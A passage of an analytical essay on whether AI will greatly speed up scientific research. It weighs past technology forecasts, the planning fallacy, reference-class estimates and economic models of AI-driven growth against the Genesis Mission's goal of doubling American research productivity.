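David was answering the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." He suggested that computers might be following the same path. American productivity growth did roughly double in the mid-1990s, from about 1.5% to 3% a year, more than four decades after the first commercial computers. The faster growth lasted only about ten years.

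Given this history, early disappointment is weak evidence against a new tool. Genomics, for example, looked like a failure in 2010 and somewhat better by 2020. The history also makes forecasts that give a date harder to trust, because a company can't tell from an impressive tool alone whether its gains will take five years or forty.

### More researchers for the same progress

Better tools can also speed up research without any visible effect, if the problems get harder at the same time. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured this with a simple ratio:

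research productivity = growth rate of the outcome ÷ effective number of researchers.

They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers.

Computer chips are their clearest example. From 1971 to 2014 the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but by the end that growth took 18 times as many researchers. Each therefore contributed one-eighteenth as much, a fall of about 6.5% a year. These researchers had some of the most rapidly improving tools in history, since they designed each generation of chips on computers that used the previous generation.

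The main objection is to measuring progress by percentage growth. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors about three million times. The number added each year grew by the same factor, so research productivity, measured as transistors added per researcher, rose about 165,000-fold. The economist Thomas Philippon argues in *Additive Growth* (2022) that productivity in the wider economy has grown by roughly constant amounts instead of constant percentages. If so, a falling percentage growth rate is normal and doesn't show that researchers are getting less effective.

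The right measure depends on the forecast. People who promise "a century of progress in a decade" usually assume that progress continues at a percentage rate, so Bloom and colleagues' measure suits that forecast better. Bloom and colleagues also estimate that research productivity across the American economy halves about every 13 years. At that rate, productivity would fall to 59% of its 2025 level by 2035. To double the 2025 level by then, as the Genesis Mission may intend, AI would have to make research about 3.4 times as productive as it would otherwise be.

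### Scoring long lists of forecasts

A few detailed cases can't give a success rate, so some researchers have scored whole lists of forecasts. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. It included pocket phones and home broadcasts from satellites, but also permanent bases on the Moon and human hibernation.

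Richard Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked a panel of experts to judge which of the innovations had arrived in time. Fewer than half had. The figure was about 80% in computing and communications and below 50% in every other field. Albright attributed the difference to steady, long-lasting trends in the cost and performance of the underlying parts. Forecasters could use the yearly fall in chip prices to estimate roughly when a pocket phone would be affordable, but they had no such trend for hibernation.

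*Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) found a similar division. Forecasts from the 1990s about weapons and equipment in 2020 were quite accurate overall, and significantly more accurate for technologies that gather and process information than for those that work mainly through physical effects.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) used a broader sample and found that forecasters were as likely to expect a technology too late as too early. Forecasts based on numerical trends were better at predicting when something would happen, while expert opinion was better at predicting whether it would happen at all.

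Forecasters can be right that a technology will arrive but wrong about when, as industry insiders were with self-driving cars. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, a sceptical essay from 2023, cites a review of 31 predictions by insiders since 1960. All 27 that had come due were wrong, including eight by Elon Musk. Waymo now carries paying passengers without a driver in several American cities.

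Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) gives examples of people who correctly predicted what would become possible. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could carry a rocket into space, 41 years before a rocket reached it. Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years early. Epoch AI acknowledges that it chose successful examples. Neither prediction had to say when the technology would arrive.

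Forecasts of a general acceleration have a weaker record. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal output kept doubling, and he extended the pattern to technology and then to thought. By 1909 he expected the rate of progress to approach "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, according to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025). He assumed that everything else would follow a real trend in one input.

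All these scores depend on judgement, because reviewers have to decide whether a rare or expensive device counts as having arrived. A list of safe predictions will also score better than a list of bold ones. And a list of expected inventions isn't marked down for leaving out something that later arrives, such as cheap solar power.

### Solar panels and DNA sequencing

Energy researchers made that error on a large scale. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from models that researchers use to study climate policy.

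| | Yearly fall in cost | Cost in 2020 compared with 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Average projection | 2.6% | 77% |
| Upper limit of all projections | 6% | 54% |
| What happened | 15% | 20% |

All 2,905 projections were too low. Many modellers had assumed that progress would slow or that costs would soon stop falling. They would have done better to assume that the price of solar panels would keep falling by about 20% each time total production doubled, as it had for decades. At that rate, ten doublings would cut the price to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of its starting level. Production kept doubling because cheaper panels attracted more buyers.

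DNA sequencing improved even more. The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimates that sequencing one human genome cost $95 million in September 2001 and $525 in May 2022. If the cost had halved every two years, in line with Moore's law, it would have been about $74,000 in 2022, roughly 140 times the actual cost. Ambitious forecasts were more accurate than cautious ones here. In 2004 the institute set out to reach $1,000 within ten years, and by late 2015 the cost was below $1,500.

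BCG's forecast also dates from 2001. Sequencing has since become more than 100,000 times cheaper, which would have sounded like a reckless prediction at the time, but the more cautious-sounding prediction that drugs would become a third cheaper as a result would have been wrong. Sequencing is one task in a drug project, and speeding it up did little for the later stages.

### AI and mathematics

Some forecasts about AI have been too optimistic and others too pessimistic. In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. A computer first beat the world chess champion in a match in 1997, nearly 30 years late.

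More recent forecasts have been too low. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at Berkeley, had professional forecasters predict AI scores on MATH, a set of competition math problems. He reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) that they had expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the best model reached 50.3%, roughly the score they had expected for 2025.

In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Forecasters with excellent records on other questions gave it 2.3%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

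The largest forecasting error was in research mathematics. In late 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The typical respondent gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by about 2050.

It took three years. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers and one of the Millennium problems. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), from the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that he found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

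Alpöge guided the approach for much of the work, so a strict judge might not count it as AI solving the problem alone. Other results from 2026 needed less guidance. In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model solved or made progress on 372 of them, about 9%. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch.

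In 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began a five-year project to write most of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes how dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote a complete version in 11 days, about 165 times faster than five years. This speed-up is rough because five years was the planned length of Buzzard's project, and his team also wanted to build material that other mathematicians could reuse.

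Sceptics of AI also made forecasts that proved wrong. The Gradient's essay quoted an analysis that called another tenfold increase in training computation impractical, and AI companies have since exceeded that increase by a wide margin. The essay's economic argument, that progress depends on the hardest remaining steps, has held up better. Mathematics has few such steps outside the reasoning itself, because theorems don't need to be manufactured or tested for ageing as materials do.

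### Why some forecasts were too low

The underestimated technologies seem to differ from the overestimated ones in three ways. First, they are easy to reproduce. Solar panels and sequencing machines are identical units, so makers can learn from thousands or millions of copies, and copying software costs almost nothing. Second, developers can check a result quickly and cheaply. Third, few outsiders have to approve an improvement before people can use it.

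| Case | Forecasts | Identical units | Time to check a result | Outside approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | Too low | Yes | Minutes for output, years for lifetime | Light |
| DNA sequencing for research | Too low | Yes | Hours to days | Light |
| AI mathematics | Too low since 2021 | Yes | A day or so in Lean | None |
| Self-driving cars | Too high | Yes | Millions of miles of driving | Heavy |
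| Drugs from genomics | Too high | No | Years of trials | Heavy |
| Materials Genome Initiative | Goal not shown to have been met | No | Months to years | Heavy for aircraft |

The quick check must also measure what people want. High-throughput screening was fast, cheap and repetitive, but compounds that scored well often did not turn out to be good drugs.

Covid-19 vaccines are a harder test of this explanation than the six cases, because it is easy to find an explanation that fits outcomes already known. The vaccines needed trials with tens of thousands of people and approval from cautious regulators, so if the explanation is right, forecasts should have been too optimistic. Early in 2020 American officials spoke of having a vaccine in 12 to 18 months. Many specialists thought this unrealistic, since the fastest earlier vaccine, for mumps, had taken about four years. Britain authorised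 the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December 2020, less than 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome.

Part of the explanation still holds. The disease was spreading so fast that Pfizer's trial of about 43,000 people recorded the 170 infections it needed in under four months, so testing the vaccine was quick, though expensive. Researchers had also spent decades on the underlying method and had already studied related viruses.

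The vaccine approvals fit less well, because regulators reviewed data as it arrived and governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Governments can therefore reduce the delay from outside approval, at least when they are willing to spend heavily and risk waste. A battery that must last ten years has no equivalent of a fast-spreading virus to speed up its testing, but regulators and customers could still review the results as they came in.

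Deloitte notes that the industry did not keep working this way after the emergency eased. In 2024, the final stage of clinical trials took 12% longer than in 2023.

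## Why broad forecasts tend to run high, and the case that this time differs

People who expect AI to speed up research as a whole usually reason in five steps:

1. AI greatly speeds up some research tasks.
2. Those tasks are typical of the rest of research, or soon will be.
3. Researchers can speed up, skip or run in parallel the steps that remain.
4. Organisations and regulators will adapt.
5. Therefore research as a whole will speed up by a similar multiple.

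Few forecasters state the argument this bluntly, and some make a weaker claim in its last step. Amodei, for example, expects AI up to 100 times as fast as a person to speed up progress in biology only tenfold.

### From fast tasks to fast research

The evidence for the first premise is good. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman reports that two new AI systems, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, did in hours the reading, hypothesis-building and data analysis that usually take a team weeks or months. Some of the reported speedups have weak support. FutureHouse's claim that its later system, Kosmos, does six months of research in a day rests on early users' estimates, and such estimates can be wrong. The programmers in METR's first trial thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. But some large gains, such as those in weather forecasting,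 have held up against strong baselines.

General-purpose models support the second premise. The same model can write code, prove a theorem and choose the next sample for a furnace, so developers no longer need a new program for each task. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) note in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the length of machine learning tasks that leading models could complete was doubling about every seven months.

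Duraisamy objects that AI takes over tasks whose results people can check clearly and easily. In his own field, turbulence, researchers don't always agree on what counts as progress. He also estimates that AlphaFold, the protein-structure program, relied on data that had taken about 100,000 PhD-years to collect, and few materials problems have that much data. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones. They had AI agents write research papers, and expert reviewers rejected the papers. The gap may close, and Kapoor and his co-authors plan to repeat the test with better models. For now, the tasks that AI does best are not typical of research that involves making and testing things.

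MacAskill and Moorhouse give the fullest defence of the third premise. If physical experiments are the bottleneck, they argue, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of thought on designing the most useful ones. People could run more experiments side by side, and simulation could replace others. That helps less when each experiment depends on the last. In a footnote, they try a model in which extra researchers run out of work they can do in parallel. A ten-million-fold increase in researchers then raises technological growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year, about 13 times, but this doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that once the model includes this, the case for a tenfold speed-up is no longer clear.

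Their other reply is that overall progress depends on the average field, not the slowest. Even with no progress in medicine, they write, enough progress in mathematics, computer science and similar fields could amount to a century's worth in a decade. That may be true of technology in general, but a battery company that needs a qualified material can't substitute progress in mathematics for it.

The start-up Capable offers some support for the fourth premise. According to Blekhman, it announced a laboratory that can go from designing a drug with AI to experimental data in 24 hours. It built its own facility for testing in mice, got its procedures approved in advance and kept vets on standby. Only one of the six parts of its system is AI for drug design. Blekhman takes this as evidence that the speed came from reorganising the laboratory, and he notes that university researchers still wait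 12 to 18 months for a grant. But the example also shows that a determined organisation can remove delays that others accept. It is unclear how many will do so, or how soon.

Even if all four premises are partly true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the steps AI doesn't speed up limit the overall gain. Duraisamy uses Amdahl's law, which describes this limit, to compare two fields. He guesses that AI could address about 90% of what slows down pure mathematics, which would allow at most a tenfold speed-up, but only about 30% of what slows down commercial aviation, which would allow at most about a 1.4-fold speed-up. He warns that these shares could change as AI improves. To speed up aviation tenfold, AI would have to remove nine-tenths of the time, including most of the time spent on testing, certification and building factories.

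### Showcase tasks and long lists

Developers naturally demonstrate AI on the tasks where it does best, so even accurate demonstrations can lead readers to overestimate how much it speeds up a whole project. Suppose a project has ten tasks that take a month each. AI makes one of them 100 times faster and two of them three times faster, and leaves the other seven unchanged. The project now takes 7.7 months, a speed-up of 1.3, but a demonstration of the first task shows a speed-up of 100.

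The way people count can also make a task multiple far larger. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, described AlphaFold's achievement as "a billion years of PhD time done in one year". The program has predicted more than 200 million structures, which gives a billion years if each would have taken a doctoral student five years. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratory methods would have needed 80 years and 300 billion hours of work, or about 150 million working years. The multiple for the same achievement is therefore 80, 150 million or a billion, and none of these figures measures how much sooner a patient gets a new drug.

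Counting candidates as discoveries has a similar effect. A list as long as GNoME's doesn't help a laboratory test more materials, so the candidates' ranking matters more than their number. A comment on Blekhman's essay suggests including two or three lower-ranked candidates in each round of tests as a simple check. If they succeed as often as the top-ranked ones, the ranking isn't helping.

### The planning fallacy

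People also underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late, a tendency psychologists call the planning fallacy. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their theses when they would hand them in, and when they would do so if everything went as well, or as badly, as it possibly could.

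| Students' forecast | Average days predicted | Share who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 | 48.7% |

The students took 55.5 days on average, excluding four who still hadn't finished two semesters later. Their forecasts were too early but still informative, since students who predicted a later date tended to finish later. *Backward planning*, a later study, notes that researchers have found the same bias across many personal, academic and work-related tasks.

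Buehler and his colleagues explain this by saying that people plan from what psychologists call the inside view. People imagine the steps to the finish but rarely include setbacks such as a broken furnace or a bankrupt supplier. When they remember an earlier delay, they tend to blame it on something that won't happen again.

The planning fallacy particularly affects forecasts of speed-ups, because these often compare how long new projects are planned to take with how long past ones actually took. Suppose past projects took ten years, including delays, and a team using AI plans to finish in five. The team would appear to have doubled its speed. But if its plan is as optimistic as the thesis students' plans were, the project will take 8.2 years, and the real speed-up will be about 1.2 times. Students are only a rough guide to engineering teams, but the T-7A trainer and the DARPA vehicle programme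 both began with confident schedules.

### Who gains from a high number

Buehler and colleagues also mention that people who propose large government projects may deliberately give optimistic costs and dates to win approval. The Genesis Mission depends on money from Congress, and a promise to double the productivity of American research is easier to defend in a budget hearing than a promise to raise it by 15%.

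Companies have customers and investors to persuade. Amodei wrote in 2024 that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they describe the benefits of AI, and gave this as one reason Anthropic had said little about them. Two years later, he forecast the end of several major diseases in a video for Anthropic's share offering. He had made a similar forecast before the company needed to sell shares, and the setting doesn't make the forecast wrong, but investors should want independent evidence.

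Journals are also more likely to publish a large speed-up than a small one. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024), a paper on AI hype among researchers, attributes misleading claims to causes ranging from faulty tests and poor data to deception.

Selection can inflate reported gains even if everyone is honest. Suppose ten teams estimate the gain from the same tool, the true gain is 2, and their estimates have a typical error of 0.5. If a funder backs the team with the highest estimate, or a journal publishes only that one, the reported gain will average about 2.8. Selection can also lower the reported gain, for example if an editor who wants a sceptical article chooses the lowest estimate. Companies that fear regulation have a reason to play down what their products can do.

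### Choosing a reference class

The usual remedy for the planning fallacy is reference-class forecasting. The forecaster starts from how similar past projects turned out, rather than imagining how the new one will go. She then adjusts for what is special about the new case. In one of Buehler and colleagues' later experiments, the bias disappeared when students had to connect their past experience with their forecast. The essay *Planning Fallacy* recommends ignoring the special features altogether, but only for projects broadly similar to earlier ones.

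Take the forecast that American research will double its pace within ten years. For small sets of cases, a simple rule gives a starting estimate:

chance of success = (past successes + 1) ÷ (past cases + 2).

The added numbers keep the rule from treating two failures as proof that success is impossible.

| Reference class | Record | Starting estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Industry-wide efforts to speed up research: genomics for drugs, the Materials Genome Initiative | 0 of 2 shown to have met their aims | 25% |
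| Decades of general technological progress, 1930–2020 | 0 of 9 doubled the pace, or 1 if the 1990s count | 9% or 18% |
| AI companies with early access to new models | 1 of 2, if Anthropic's 1.9 counts as a doubling | 50% |
| Types of algorithm | About half typically doubled in efficiency within a decade | About 50% |

The second row relies on an estimate, cited by MacAskill and Moorhouse, that the effective number of researchers rose about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020 while the rate of technological progress stayed roughly constant. The 1990s are hard to count because the faster growth in American productivity didn't last. The last row comes from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which reports that, for problems with very large datasets, nearly half of algorithm types barely improved over several decades, while the rest doubled in efficiency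 every three years or faster.

Epoch AI calls arguments over such choices "reference class tennis". Each side can answer the other's example with one of its own. There are still grounds for choosing, however. Doubling an algorithm's efficiency improves a product, which is much easier than doubling the speed of research. AI companies also run most of their experiments on computers, whereas the Genesis Mission adapts existing models for use in existing laboratories. The mission therefore most resembles the first row, though the 25% there depends heavily on the rule because the row has only two cases. A forecaster could reasonably start between 9 and 25% and adjust upwards, because AI is improving much faster than the databases and models of 2011 did.

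### AI that replaces researchers

In most of these cases, people did the research with the help of a better tool. The argument for a large acceleration is about AI that does nearly all of the thinking itself, so its supporters can fairly say that no past case resembles it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse start from a standard equation in growth economics:

growth rate of technology = *α* × *S*^0.75 ÷ *A*^2.4.

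*S* is total research effort, *A* is the current level of technology and *α* is a constant. The exponent 0.75 allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, and dividing by *A*^2.4 allows for ideas getting harder to find. To fit a century of progress into a decade, research effort would have to grow about 600-fold, roughly doubling each year. In the paper's cautious scenario, AI research effort first matches that of all human researchers combined, then grows fivefold a year for a decade. That ten-million-fold increase would be enough for more than 300 years of progress at the old rate.

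They then allow for experiments and equipment by raising the requirement from roughly 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold, which their scenario still easily exceeds. To get there, they combine thinking, *C*, and physical work and equipment, *P*, by multiplication:

*S* = *C*^0.7 × *P*^0.3.

With this formula, enough thinking can make up for any shortage of furnaces. This is the same as setting *θ* to 0 in Benjamin Jones's model of bottlenecks. If *θ* is −1 instead, with the same weights, unlimited thinking raises research effort by a factor of only 3.3 (1 ÷ 0.3) unless physical inputs grow too. Much of the difference between a modest speed-up and an explosive one therefore comes from the assumed value of *θ*, for which there is little direct evidence at such extreme ratios of thinking to equipment.

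### Robots that build robots

Physical production might also grow. *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) describes three stages. AI would first direct human workers, for example by watching through their phone cameras and advising them. Forethought guesses that this could raise physical output about tenfold, with workers twice as productive, firms three times as well run and twice as many people doing manual work. Robots would then take over the work and build more robots, and very small machines might eventually build more of themselves even faster.

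The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Forethought estimates that a doubling would take about a year with AI in control. One of its calculations starts from American manufacturers, which in 2022 produced about half as much value as their buildings and equipment were worth. At that rate, factories could reproduce themselves in about two years, and Forethought expects constant operation and better management to shorten that time. Forethought calls the work a rough research note.

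*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses more detailed data. Here, AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. Binder took US government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, replaced the human workers with robots and computers, and calculated how fast such an economy could grow. Its output would double about once a year, or in well under two years if construction delays are included. A $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of labour that costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

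Binder expects a slower start, with total production taking several years to double, because few autonomous robots exist and the machines that make them are scarce. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that the analyses show such an explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, since the calculation assumes robots that can do any factory job.

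The forecast is also about production, not research. Binder deliberately assumes no new inventions, and more robots wouldn't shorten tests that have to run for a fixed time. Forethought expects some kinds of technological progress to accelerate only after the robot build-out begins.

### Feedback through AI research

AI that improves AI could make all of this happen sooner. For the feedback to keep accelerating, each doubling of research effort must at least double the software's performance. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this with the Xerox 914 of 1959, the first successful office photocopier. It helped its designers a little with the next photocopier by saving them some trips to the library, but the effect died out almost at once.

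In its report on software, Forethought estimates that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months. It finds that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which would be enough for the feedback to continue. Slow training runs and a fixed supply of computers for experiments could still stop it. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of accelerating feedback at roughly even.

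Amodei expects less from AI improving itself than many of his readers do. In a footnote reproduced in an online discussion of his essay, he agrees that AI will probably improve itself, but thinks other limits will soon matter more than intelligence. He is open to 1,000 years of biological progress happening in five to ten years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress happening in one, because experiments and equipment have to go through a certain number of rounds.

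### The pace of human change

Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but they expect its effects to depend more on how fast people and organisations change. Two of them had made a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet.

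Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. Some people say superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and others answer that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues think the second group is right about the bottleneck but should also ask whether trials could be faster, what prevents more testing by computer, and how regulators would have to change.

Amodei thinks clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The number of patients needed to detect an effect falls with the square of its size, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. If AI finds much better drugs, trials will shrink without any reform. A better alloy reduces testing less, because qualifying it for critical aircraft parts can take as many samples as qualifying a weaker one.

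Binder responds to arguments about slow adoption by saying that it can delay an industrial explosion but not prevent one. He writes that a few years hardly matter when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable over the long run, but a delay of a few years could determine whether a promise due in 2035 is met.

*The missing quadrant* announces a new research organisation, STABL, and sets out its research agenda. The paper doesn't estimate the extent to which human change slows AI's effects, so it can't rule out a tenfold speed-up or support a particular lower figure.

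### One technology at a time

In July 2026 Epoch AI argued that forecasters had thought hard about how capable AI might become and hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies are to develop. It proposed a procedure with three steps:

1. Choose a technology and define it precisely.
2. State what the AI can do, how many copies there are, how fast they run and what machines they control.
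3. Estimate how long this AI would need to develop the technology, or what resources it would use.

AI's effect on the pace of research could differ greatly between a new battery and a machine that copies itself, and a single multiple for "research" hides that difference. Epoch AI concedes that nobody can model a superintelligence in detail, but thinks forecasters can still learn something by modeling weaker AI. If a billion AIs at the level of top human experts could build a technology within a few years, smarter ones could too. Otherwise, the calculation would show which obstacle to argue about.

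Epoch AI could name only one public example, Damon Binder's work on solar power. In *The AI industrial explosion, part 4*, he asks how quickly a solar power system could produce the energy needed to build another:

energy payback time = energy to build the system ÷ energy it produces per day.

A panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day pays back its energy in ten days. Today's silicon panels need about a year, mostly because manufacturers build them to survive outdoors for decades. Binder designed a system to last one year. It uses iron batteries and thin plastic panels with a light-absorbing layer of perovskite, which robots would roll out and staple to the ground. With storage and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the payback time is about ten days. After he added factories and delays, the shortest possible doubling time across his designs was between about ten days and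 a month.

This calculation, which uses Epoch AI's approach, gives a physical limit that readers can check from the mass and energy of each layer. It also identifies specific problems. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out at around 100 terawatts, a few times the world's present power use, and one battery catalyst needs to last a year but has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. Binder suspects that robots and chips, which have longer supply chains, would limit growth more than energy does.

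But he assumes decades of engineering advances and then asks how fast people or robots could build the result. He doesn't estimate how long the AI would need to make those advances, which is Epoch AI's third step. That time would include finding a perovskite film and a catalyst that last a year outdoors. The short design life would help, because a one-year panel needs less evidence of durability than a 25-year panel.

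### What people can measure now

Some of these disagreements are about facts that researchers could establish with existing AI. Others depend on systems that nobody has built.

| Question | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|
| How much of a project consists of tasks AI can do? | Time records from finished projects |
| Does AI's ranking help laboratories make more new materials? | Tests of high- and low-ranked candidates side by side |
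| Can AI agents do open-ended research? | Repeated expert review of their work |
| How quickly do companies and regulators change? | Records of adoption and approval times |
| Can AI do nearly all of a researcher's thinking? | Largely, building it |
| How far can vast amounts of thinking replace experiments? | Small trials now, but only at modest ratios |
| How fast can robots build robots? | Robots that can do most factory jobs |
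| Will AI research keep accelerating itself? | Several generations of AI built mostly by AI |

The Genesis Mission's doubling depends mainly on the first four questions, so the record of earlier research tools matters for it. The tenfold forecasts depend mainly on the last four. A poor record for databases and screening robots is weak evidence about AI that could replace the people who use them. A fast surrogate model is equally weak evidence that such AI will arrive soon.

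Early signs should appear for even the last four questions. If the robot build-out begins, the doubling time of the world's robot stock should fall well below six years, and this should happen before materials laboratories see much of the benefit.
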